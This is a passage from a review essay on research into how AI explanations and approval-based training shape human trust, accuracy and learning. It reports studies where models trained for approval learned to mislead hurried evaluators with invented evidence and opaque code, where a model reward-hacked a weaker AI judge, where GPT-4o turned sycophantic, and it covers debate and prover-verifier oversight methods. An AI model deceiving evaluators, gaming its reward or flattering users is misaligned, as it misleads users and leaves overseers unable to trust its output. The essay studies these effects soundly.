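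Suppose a mistake that the explanation causes is h times as bad as one it prevents. The break-even point becomes

a = 6.5h / (4.8 + 6.5h)

With h = 5, the AI has to be correct about 87% of the time before the explanation does more good than harm, and with h = 10, about 93%. At the AI's accuracy in the experiment, the explanation does more harm than good if h is above about 3.7.

The harm may also fall on the same people every time. Xu and colleagues found that the AI tended to fail on images with atypical symptoms or unexpected features, and that people sometimes did better on these. A patient with an unusual mole gets little benefit from the AI's accuracy on ordinary ones. If that patient asks again, or asks a friend to try, the program will probably make the same mistake and give an equally convincing explanation.

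### Physicians and medical students

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, and the written explanation was the least useful kind of help for them. The prediction alone raised the accuracy of their first-choice diagnosis by 25.8 points, compared with 17.7 points for the prediction with an explanation, though the difference could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed.

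Columbia DBMI describes expertise as a firewall. The lead researcher suggests that experts check an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people treat the explanation as part of the evidence. This is plausible and agrees with the older finding that irrelevant neuroscience impressed novices but not neuroscience experts.

However, the physicians had a much harder task. They had to name the disease in each photograph, rather than choose between two diagnoses, and the photographs covered 34 conditions. Without the AI, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy had little room to fall. A physician who abandoned a wrong diagnosis for the AI's wrong diagnosis would have been misled, but the accuracy figures would not show it. The lay people started at about 70%, so their accuracy could fall much further. Xu and colleagues say that the two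 studies are not directly comparable.

To separate the effect of expertise from that of task difficulty, the researchers gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They classed participants as "deferential" if they were right only on images the AI had also got right. Deferential participants were more common among the students, by 6.7 percentage points after adjusting for other differences (p = 0.04).

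This is a fairer comparison, but the measure partly reflects ability. A student who ignored the AI and didn't recognise the diseases it got wrong would still count as deferential. The same problem affects the finding that deferential lay people were less accurate to start with (65.8% against 72.5%), since participants had to correctly diagnose at least one case the AI got wrong to avoid the label. Counting how often people wrote down the AI's wrong diagnosis would measure deference more directly.

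### Making the explanation more persuasive

If explanations work mainly by persuading, more persuasive ones should make people follow the AI more without making them more accurate. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 320 people in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Participants read a table of facts about a person and predicted either whether the person earned more than a certain amount or, for students, whether they had passed a course. They also saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right roughly 67% to 76% of the time. Some saw only the prediction, and others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation, which appeared word by word as in a chatbot.

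Explanations made people follow the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44). An exploratory analysis suggested that the more persuasive explanations may have slowed people down and made them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

After each decision, the participants learned whether they had been right, which is feedback chatbot users usually don't get. They could therefore have noticed how often the AI made mistakes, but the explanations still increased their reliance on it.

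In all of these experiments, the models' explanations were meant to justify answers, not to deceive. Marusich and colleagues cite work by Danry and colleagues (2025) in which deliberately deceptive explanations persuaded people more than accurate explanations or no explanation did. Experiments that use a model's ordinary mistakes may therefore understate how much a dishonest developer or user could mislead people.

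This pattern also appeared before chatbots. Palod and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations from earlier AI systems made people agree with the system whether or not it was right.

### Step-by-step explanations for radiologists

The best evidence that explanations can improve decisions comes from experts. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 real patients from a short description and at least one scan. The radiologists had 13.6 years of medical experience on average. One group worked without AI, and the others saw one of three kinds of output from OpenAI's GPT-4:

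- **Standard output:** a single diagnosis, with little or no explanation.
- **List of diagnoses:** the five likeliest diagnoses in order, each with a short justification.
- **Step-by-step explanation:** a single diagnosis with the reasoning that led to it.

Radiologists who saw step-by-step explanations were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the standard output (p = 0.04). Neither of the other formats significantly improved accuracy over working without AI.

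The advantage over the standard output is hard to interpret because the explanations came with better advice. GPT-4's diagnosis was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, compared with 75% for the standard output. That difference alone could account for up to about 5 points of the 7.2-point advantage.

Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for the correctness of GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations, and the step-by-step format still had a significant advantage. They also looked only at cases where GPT-4 was consistently right or consistently wrong in all three formats. On those cases, the radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step explanations, 89.6% with the standard output and 95.8% with the list, and the step-by-step format had no significant effect. They point out that this test leaves out the cases where the AI's help made the most difference. It is still the cleanest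 comparison of the formats, because the quality of the advice was the same.

The researchers believe that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists spot GPT-4's mistakes, but radiologists who could read it did not clearly reject more wrong diagnoses. They followed 30.4% of wrong diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning, and between 25.0% and 30.6% with the standard output, depending on whether its brief explanation was correct. The difference was larger for right diagnoses, which they followed between 90.8% and 94.0% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and between 81.2% and 90.1% with the standard output. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so an explanation could have raised their scores just by making them follow GPT-4 more often.

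The experiment suggests that trained readers can use a detailed explanation without becoming much more likely to accept wrong advice, unlike Xu and colleagues' lay participants. It is still unclear whether the explanation also makes radiologists better at catching mistakes. The radiologists rated all three formats about equally helpful, so their ratings did not show which one went with the most accurate diagnoses.

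### Showing both sides

A one-sided explanation can make a wrong answer look right, so an obvious remedy is to also show the case against the answer. Palod and colleagues compare this to peer review, in which reviewers list a paper's strengths and weaknesses and someone else decides.

One of their examples, in which DeepSeek R1 had correctly evaluated an integral, shows how this might work. The case for the answer set out the calculation. The case against it consisted only of suggestions that someone might have misapplied a rule or got a sign wrong, with no actual mistake identified. A reader who noticed how weak these objections were could reasonably take that as a sign that the answer was right. When an answer is wrong, a model arguing against it can point to a real mistake, if it can find one.

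The evidence for showing both sides is promising but thin. People who saw both sides accepted 46.9% of wrong answers, the lowest share of any group, but they also accepted fewer right answers than people who saw the raw reasoning (67.7% against 75.0%). The two groups gave the same share of correct verdicts. Palod and colleagues recommend showing both sides especially to people who can't solve the problem themselves. Among those people, however, the group that saw the raw reasoning gave slightly more correct verdicts (58.9% against 56.7%) and had slightly lower false trust.

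Showing both sides could also mislead people. Palod and colleagues allowed each side up to 250 words, however strong its arguments were. A chatbot that did the same for vaccine safety would give weak objections as much space as strong evidence. Experts looked for this fault, among others, in Tiller and colleagues' audit of health answers.

A longer list of possibilities doesn't necessarily make people more critical either. The radiologists who saw five possible diagnoses followed GPT-4's first choice in 63.3% to 80.0% of the cases where it was wrong, far more often than with either of the other formats. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop thinking of other possibilities. The content of the lists may also matter. In the example they print, GPT-4 wrongly calls "metastatic carcinoma" the best fit for a patient with a melanoma of the eye. It uses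 the other four entries to explain why those diagnoses are less likely, so nearly all of the list supports the first choice even though it looks balanced.

### Sources, warnings and thinking first

A different approach is to give people information that is hard to produce for a wrong answer. Kim and colleagues (2025), whose work Palod and colleagues summarise, tested how explanations, sources and inconsistencies affected people's reliance on AI answers to general-knowledge questions. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources and inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones.

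Inconsistencies are useful because a reader can spot them without knowing the subject. If one sentence in an explanation of the seasons puts the Earth nearest the Sun in July and another puts it nearest in January, any careful reader can tell that something is wrong. If a model became more consistent without becoming more accurate, readers would lose this clue.

Other remedies have had mixed results. Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that showing people how confident an AI was in each prediction helped them adjust their trust but did not make their decisions more accurate. Bo and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of discouraging overreliance on language models, and later papers disagree about the results. Palod and colleagues write that these methods reduced overreliance but did not help people rely on the AI appropriately, while Marusich and colleagues report that a permanent disclaimer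 did help.

Xu and colleagues recommend asking people to make their own diagnosis before they see the AI's, which should at least make them notice when they disagree with it. The share of physicians who counted as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's prediction and a written explanation first than when they made their own diagnosis first. Among lay people, the share was 8.4 points higher on average, but that difference could be due to chance. The order did not significantly affect either group's final accuracy, so the experiment only weakly supports the recommendation.

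### How far the results apply to everyday use

Wrong answers are much more common in these experiments than in ordinary use. Palod and colleagues made half of the answers wrong because every kind of explanation would look successful if the AI were almost always right.

But the proportion of wrong answers can change which explanation works best. Suppose people accepted right and wrong answers at the rates in Palod and colleagues' study, but the AI was right 90% of the time. About 59% of their verdicts would be correct with the answer alone, 71% with an explanation in favour and 66% with arguments for and against. The one-sided explanation would now do better than the two-sided one, because there would be more right answers to accept than wrong ones to reject. Someone who accepted every answer would do better still, at 90%. People would probably become more trusting if they knew that the AI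 was usually right, so these figures are not forecasts, but they show why an evaluator should report acceptance of right and wrong answers separately, then calculate the share of correct verdicts at the AI accuracy users will encounter.

Most participants also had to decide without looking anything up. Palod and colleagues needed this restriction to isolate the effect of the explanation, but someone with a worrying mole can search the web or see a doctor. An explanation might give them a term to search for, or discourage them from checking by making the matter seem settled. An experiment that prevents people from seeking more information can't measure either effect. Participants also couldn't ask the AI a follow-up question, which might expose a mistake or bring another convincing argument for it.

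The studies also used old models. GPT-4, GPT-4V and DeepSeek R1 made many mistakes that newer models would avoid, so the AI accuracy in these studies is out of date. The mistakes newer models still make may be harder for lay people to notice if those models give more convincing explanations for them.

Finally, the answers in these experiments, such as a number or a diagnosis, can be given without an explanation, but the answer to a question such as why summer is warm is itself an explanation. To apply the design to such questions, researchers would have to write right and wrong explanations that are equally clear and fluent, then compare how often lay people accept each.

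## Experiments that train models to win approval

When developers train a chatbot on people's ratings, flaws in those ratings can carry over to the chatbot. Rewarding a model for approval might make it more accurate, or might only improve how it presents its answers, whether right or wrong.

### Picking the best-rated of 16 answers

The simplest way to optimise for approval is to have a model write several answers and keep the one that people rate highest. Suppose it writes 16 answers to a question, and ratings have a correlation of 0.3 with accuracy (0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one). The rest of each rating reflects the quality of the presentation, which is independent of accuracy. With all three in standard deviations from their averages,

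rating = 0.3 × accuracy + 0.954 × presentation

The second weight is √(1 − 0.3²), which gives the ratings a standard deviation of 1. If accuracy and presentation follow bell curves, the highest of 16 ratings is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The expected gains for the chosen answer are

accuracy: 0.3 × 1.77 ≈ 0.5 standard deviations

presentation: 0.954 × 1.77 ≈ 1.7 standard deviations

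That is enough to move an average answer to about the 70th percentile for accuracy and the 95th for presentation. Readers are better off with this answer than with a random one, but its rating overstates the gain in accuracy more than threefold. Picking from 1,000 answers would raise the gains to about 1.0 standard deviations for accuracy and 3.1 for presentation, which is the same ratio.

Accuracy would fall if raters preferred wrong answers, as they might on questions about the seasons. With the weights above, it would also fall if the correlation between presentation and accuracy were below about −0.31 (−0.3 / 0.954), meaning that better-presented answers tended to be less accurate. An invented statistic, for example, can make an answer both more impressive and less accurate.

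The correlation also has to hold among answers to the same question. If raters only know that answers to easy questions are more reliable than answers to hard ones, picking their favorite of 16 answers to one question won't improve accuracy. Training can go further than picking and lead a model to write answers unlike any that the raters originally judged, for which the correlation may be lower or even negative.

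### Hurried evaluators and wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how training models to win approval affects people. They trained small models on two tasks and had evaluators judge the models' answers to 250 questions per task, from before and after the training.

- **Reading:** The model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the text and three minutes to decide which answer was right.
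- **Programming:** The model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and could run it on tests of their own.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

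| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct after training. In the first reading experiment, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance, although they earned twice as much for a correct verdict and used their full three minutes. Most people would have needed about 15 minutes to read the texts.

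After training, the reading models backed wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. The programs became harder to read, and even faulty ones often passed every test the students wrote. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for being correct, the models became more accurate and misled people much less often.

### Doubts about the experiment

This experiment, which researchers often cited as evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people, is weaker evidence than it first seemed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report what they consider major bugs in its code. During training, the software cut the reading texts to roughly a tenth of their average length, so the model usually lacked the information needed to answer correctly. The reward models never received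 the texts, so they could only reward arguments that sounded right.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with the full texts, a newer model, and instructions to reason before answering. Accuracy now rose along with the reward. When they removed the texts again, accuracy was much lower but still didn't fall during training, so the newer model or the reasoning may explain part of the difference. They didn't repeat the other two versions or any of the tests on people.

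Though the set-up is flawed, a reward model without access to the text is in much the same position as a lay person reading about an unfamiliar subject. The experiment is therefore useful evidence about training on judgments by people who can't check the facts, but it can't establish how often ordinary training has this effect.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) later found a similar effect with a language model as the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker model judged its answers correct. The judge's approval kept rising, but accuracy peaked and then declined, and the judge became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. A developer without the researchers' answer key would have seen only the rising approval.

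### Training for political persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured persuasion directly in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025). Almost 77,000 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement before and after chatting with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. The researchers then used a language model with web search to check 466,769 of the models' claims. The checking model's accuracy scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84).

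One training method closely resembles the selection calculation. At each turn, the model wrote at least 12 replies, and a reward model chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. The table compares this method with two other changes in training. It gives persuasion in points on a 100-point agreement scale, and accuracy as the change in the percentage of claims the checker rated accurate.

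| Change | Persuasion | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks replies (open-source Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Model imitates earlier persuasive chats (same models) | +0.3, could be chance | +4.9 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |

Picking persuasive replies slightly lowered accuracy, so it seems the more persuasive candidates tended to be less accurate. The difference between the two versions of GPT-4o was much larger, but it came from OpenAI's training, whose details are not public.

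Prompting had a similar effect. Telling models to argue with facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than simply telling them to be persuasive. But the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was less accurate with this prompt: 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts.

Models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims, and when they made more claims, a larger share tended to be wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training produced 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate (about seven), compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0% (about one). But the false claims themselves may not have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive.

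The task for these models was to change political opinions, not to explain anything, so the figures can't be applied to ordinary explanations. But a chatbot can fill an explanation with claims just as easily, and lay readers tend to prefer longer explanations with more causes.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

A later update to GPT-4o shows how user approval can mislead a developer. OpenAI released it in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April because it made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

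OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Users can click thumbs-up as soon as they read advice, but may only find out weeks later whether it was good.

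Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the pre-release tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response and later called the decision "the wrong call".

This is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, and it doesn't separate the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes or give figures for factual accuracy. The expert testers were experienced in designing models, not specialists in medicine or law, and they noticed an odd manner rather than false statements. Still, OpenAI had both the users' approval and the experts' doubts, and it followed the wrong one, partly because only the approval came as numbers.

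### Leaderboards that correct for style

Public leaderboards also rank models by approval. On Chatbot Arena, a user types a question, sees answers from two models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into a score for each model, using a formula that predicts how often one model will beat another.

In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to this formula. In a simplified version that corrects only for length, the chance that model A beats model B is

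1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + cz))

Here a and b are the models' scores, z is the difference in length between the two answers divided by their combined length, and c is the weight that voters give to length. A gap of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) therefore matters much more between short answers than between long ones. For answers of 40 and 20 tokens, z is 0.33, but for answers of 520 and 500 it is only 0.02. The full version also counts headings, bold text and lists.

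The correction changed the rankings noticeably. The small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose. Length mattered far more than any kind of formatting.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that length and quality may go together, for example when an answer is longer because it sets out its reasoning. Correcting for length would then penalise a model for explaining things properly. The corrected score also still measures preference, so if voters like a short false answer, the correction does not remove their mistake from the ranking.

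Other leaderboards and later versions have extended the idea. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added corrections for emojis and emotional tone, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) corrects for length, formatting and how long answers take to load. Small biases in the votes can matter in training. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that biased examples making up less than 1% of the data were enough to introduce a significant preference for particular formats.

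Asking about accuracy separately may not solve the problem either. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Scoring each quality separately made language models better judges, especially of factual accuracy, but didn't significantly improve crowdworkers' ratings.

### Rewarding solutions that a weaker reader can check

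Training can also make a model's answers easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI repeated three steps to train models to write solutions to school mathematics problems.

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using problems with known answers.
2. A larger model, the prover, practises two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns a reward for solutions that are right and convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns one for solutions that are wrong but convince the verifier.
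3. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training material and start again.

The researchers also tested whether people benefited, giving 75 people 45 seconds to judge each solution. People became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful solutions with each round. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and were right much more often.

Training a model only to get the right answer made it even more accurate, but people found its solutions increasingly hard to check. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible even when the answers were right. An expert with an answer key would have scored this model highest, but a pupil could have learned little from its solutions.

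Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier. They ended each round when the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. Retraining the verifier on the resulting mistakes generally delayed this drop in later rounds. People did not become significantly better at checking these solutions, but that result comes from a ten-person pilot study with some design flaws.

The method needs problems with known answers, and the researchers tested it only on fairly easy mathematics. The gain in clarity also came with some loss of accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid that loss by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution to make it easier to check. The rewritten solutions seemed clearer and accuracy didn't suffer, but the researchers have yet to measure the improvement with human readers.

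### Debates with non-expert judges

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge picks one. The arguments respond to each other, unlike the explanations for and against that Palod and colleagues showed to users.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories that the models could read but the judges couldn't. The models could quote from the story, and software marked which quotes were genuine. Human judges who saw only the question and two possible answers chose correctly 60% of the time. Judges were right 78% of the time after questioning a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer in half the cases, and 88% of the time after a debate.

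The researchers selected 21 of 30 recruits based on how much they agreed with one another and how good their reasons were, so ordinary users might do worse. The judges were no more accurate when they could question the debaters.

Later studies used factual claims instead of stories. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing one adviser. Their final judgments correlated with the truth at 0.41 with debate and 0.20 with an adviser. If the selection calculation applied to these judgments, choosing the answers people rated highest would improve accuracy twice as much with debate as with an adviser.

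The most recent study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), is closer to asking a chatbot for an explanation. Its five experiments, with 507 participants in total, covered ten unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life". Participants who read a debate improved from 41.3% correct to 57.6% (p = 0.028), while those who heard a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

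Even after a debate, people's accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A group's weighted vote did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the increase from 50.6% to 58.4% could easily be due to chance (p = 1.0).

Comparisons with a single adviser may overstate the benefits of debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the adviser in the main experiments argues for the wrong answer half the time. A chatbot that is usually right would mislead people less often, so a debate would have fewer errors to correct.

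### When persuasiveness and accuracy rise together

Khan and colleagues also made their models more persuasive, partly by generating up to 16 arguments and picking the one most likely to convince a judge. This made the judge less accurate with a single adviser but more accurate in debates, because there the side with the right answer benefited more from the selection. The judge in these tests was a language model, GPT-4-Turbo, so the result may not hold for people.

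The genuine quotes probably mattered a great deal. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different version of the story, and the judge would have no way to tell. A link to a trial could serve the same purpose in an explanation of a medicine, provided that the reader or some software checks that the trial supports the claim.

Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues in which debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. This may explain why Carro and colleagues' own results with AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

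Debate can also improve training. In a second version of their mathematics experiment, Kenton and colleagues had the model write a solution and then criticise it. The judge read both, and the model received a higher reward in each role when the other role failed to convince the judge. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Accuracy also stayed near its peak for much longer with a critic than without one.

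This worked only after the researchers limited the length of the critic's objections. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A 150-word limit prevented this, but may also have stopped the critic from explaining complicated mistakes.

A weaker judge was easier to exploit, though letting the first model reply to the criticism made up for this. Such measures may have limits. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four methods of supervising stronger AI systems. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

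## Tests of what learners know afterwards

An explanation can win approval, convince a judge and get full marks from an expert without teaching its reader anything. To find out whether the reader has learned from it, an evaluator has to take the explanation away and ask the reader questions.

A learner does better on such a test only if the explanation was accurate enough to lead to right answers and clear enough to understand. The score depends on qualities that experts and lay readers usually judge separately, though a low score doesn't show which was missing. Experts still have to write the answer key. The evaluator also needs a pretest or a comparison group, because some learners will already know the answers.

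Some tests are harder than others. A recall test covers something the explanation stated, such as which way the Northern Hemisphere tilts in summer, and a child can pass it by remembering the words. In a transfer test, the learner has to apply the idea to a case the explanation didn't mention, such as Australia in December. A delayed test can measure either recall or transfer, but is given days or weeks later, after learners have had time to forget.

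### Two videos about force

In physics, a force on an object changes its velocity. Many people think that a moving object carries force inside it and stops when the force runs out. This belief fits everyday experience because friction slows a bicycle when the rider stops pedalling.

For *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, Kulgemeyer and Wittwer (2022) made two videos that used the example of a golf ball coming to rest. One correctly explained that friction stopped the ball, while the other taught the misconception that the ball used up its stored force. Both videos lasted a little over two minutes and had the same narrator and drawings.

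The researchers randomly assigned 149 trainee elementary school teachers to the videos. Most of the trainees had taken no physics in their last three years of school. Before and after watching, they answered nine multiple-choice questions. Each question had two answers that fit the physics and two that fit the misconception, so the researchers could score each separately. The trainees also rated their agreement with ten statements, including that the video was scientifically correct and that they now understood force.

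| | Correct video | Misconception video |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the right idea, before and after | 0.45, 0.63 | 0.48, 0.50 |
| Score for the misconception, before and after | 0.33, 0.35 | 0.34, 0.65 |
| Belief that they had understood (1 is strongest, 5 weakest) | 1.71 | 1.66 |

(The first two scores run from 0 to 1.)

The two groups were about equally sure of themselves (p = 0.57), although Kulgemeyer and Wittwer had expected the misconception to make people surer. A reader could easily tell which video was wrong from the test scores, but not from these confidence ratings.

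Viewers of the correct video chose more right answers afterwards, but they chose about as many misconception answers as before. They seem to have learned the correct idea without giving up the old one. A physicist would have approved this video and its viewers did approve it, so neither judgment would have exposed the problem.

The researchers matched the questions closely to the scripts and asked them right after the video, so the experiment mostly measured recall. The trainees may also have trusted the videos more because the videos were part of a university study. But people like such videos outside studies too. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer describe a German YouTube video that tells viewers a car has "a lot of force". By June 2021 it had nearly 600,000 views, 7,441 likes and 153 dislikes.

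### A lecture that felt better

Learners can also misjudge which of two accurate lessons taught them more. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (2019), Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues compared two ways of teaching introductory physics at Harvard. The Hechinger Report describes the design:

1. Half the students, chosen at random, heard a lecture on static equilibrium, the balance of forces on an object at rest. The other half tried problems in small groups, and the instructor showed them the solution after each attempt.
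2. The groups swapped methods for the next lesson, on fluids.
3. After each lesson, students took a 12-question test and said how far they agreed with statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this lecture".

The researchers repeated the experiment the following semester, and almost 150 students took part across both semesters. Students scored higher after solving problems but felt they had learned more from the lectures. The researchers think students took the effort of solving problems as a sign that they were learning badly. They warn that universities that judge teaching by students' impressions could promote the worse method.

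Deslauriers told the Harvard Gazette that actual learning and the feeling of learning were "strongly anticorrelated". This describes the difference between the two methods, and doesn't mean that, within one class, the students who felt they had learned the most had learned the least. Students also don't always feel they learn more from lectures. In a later trial, *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, students felt they had learned more in the active sessions. The researchers suggest that older, more experienced students may be better at judging their own learning.

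A chatbot that gives a complete, fluent explanation is like the lecture, and one that makes the user work through questions is like the problem session. If users react as the Harvard students did, a developer who relies on thumbs-up ratings will choose the first chatbot even if people learn more from the second.

### A statistics chatbot with deliberate mistakes

Learners who use a chatbot can look things up while they study, which might protect them from its mistakes. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, tested this with a chatbot that taught introductory statistics. They deliberately programmed it to make specific factual errors about the lesson topic, known as seeded errors, to see whether learners would notice them.

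The 177 participants, college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems on a site like an online course platform and asked the chatbot for help whenever they wanted. They also had an online textbook and could search the web. A button under every reply let them report a problem, and the researchers paid a small bonus for reports.

According to *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (Stevens News, 2025), an article from Li's university, learners in the study had on average only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those who didn't.

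Some participants checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew, which doesn't work for someone who knows little or has misconceptions. Others assumed the chatbot knew better, especially when the topic was new to them. People who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors more often.

People who had used chatbots less, and those whose first language wasn't English, were less likely to report a mistake. The mistakes lowered scores most among people who knew less about statistics beforehand and among women. Li suggests that teachers withhold chatbots until students have learned the basics, although beginners are the most likely to want an explanation.

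The study was quasi-experimental (it didn't rely on random assignment alone), so part of the gap in scores could reflect differences between the groups. Participants solved the practice problems with the chatbot available. Someone who copied a wrong formula lost marks immediately, but might not have remembered the formula a week later. The scores are therefore strong evidence that people act on a chatbot's mistakes, but weaker evidence that they keep believing them. Li and colleagues also found that undetected errors lowered learners' confidence in their own ability.

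When a learner has only a 15% chance of reporting an error, one learner's silence is weak evidence that an answer is right. Reports from many learners could still help to find errors, but only those that a chatbot repeats to many people. If 20 people met the same error and each independently had a 15% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.85^20, or about 96%. An expert would then have to separate the real errors from the false alarms.

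### A chatbot that always sounds unsure

A year later, in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, the same team (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested two remedies, one chatbot that always expressed uncertainty and another that gave shorter replies.

Learners adopted fewer wrong answers from the chatbot that always sounded unsure, but the effects on their learning were mixed. Learners who use the chatbot less in response also miss its correct explanations, so they learn more only if they put effort into learning in other ways. The researchers conclude that chatbots need to signal uncertainty more credibly, and that learners need support to keep working once they stop relying on the chatbot.

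Shorter replies helped people detect errors that involved a logical fallacy, but did not lead them to consult other resources more often.

### When mistakes do less harm

Wrong help doesn't always prevent learning. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups to solve 12 mathematics problems. One group got no feedback. The other three got feedback from a language model, which was always right for one group, wrong half the time for another and always wrong for the third.

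Learners whose feedback was always wrong and learners whose feedback was always right both improved significantly more than those who got none. The group with consistently wrong feedback also spent longer on the problems and felt more confused. The researchers suggest that these learners noticed the mistakes and thought harder as a result. They report no significant gain for the group whose feedback was wrong half the time. Perhaps errors are harder to notice in mixed feedback, which is also closer to what a real chatbot gives.

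The questions before and after the lesson were identical, so the test didn't measure transfer. The study's abstract also contains two contradictory claims, that learners found the always-wrong feedback the most useful and that perceived usefulness fell as errors increased.

In two earlier experiments, reported in *Math Education with Large Language Models*, Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues also found that people could learn from flawed explanations. People learned more from explanations with arithmetic errors and wrong final answers than from the correct answer alone, though less than from correct explanations.

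The type of mistake may explain why Li and colleagues' participants did so much worse. Someone who reads "3 × 4 = 14" in an otherwise sound method can still learn the method, whereas a beginner who reads a false definition of a statistical term has nothing correct to learn from it.

### A supervised tutor in British schools

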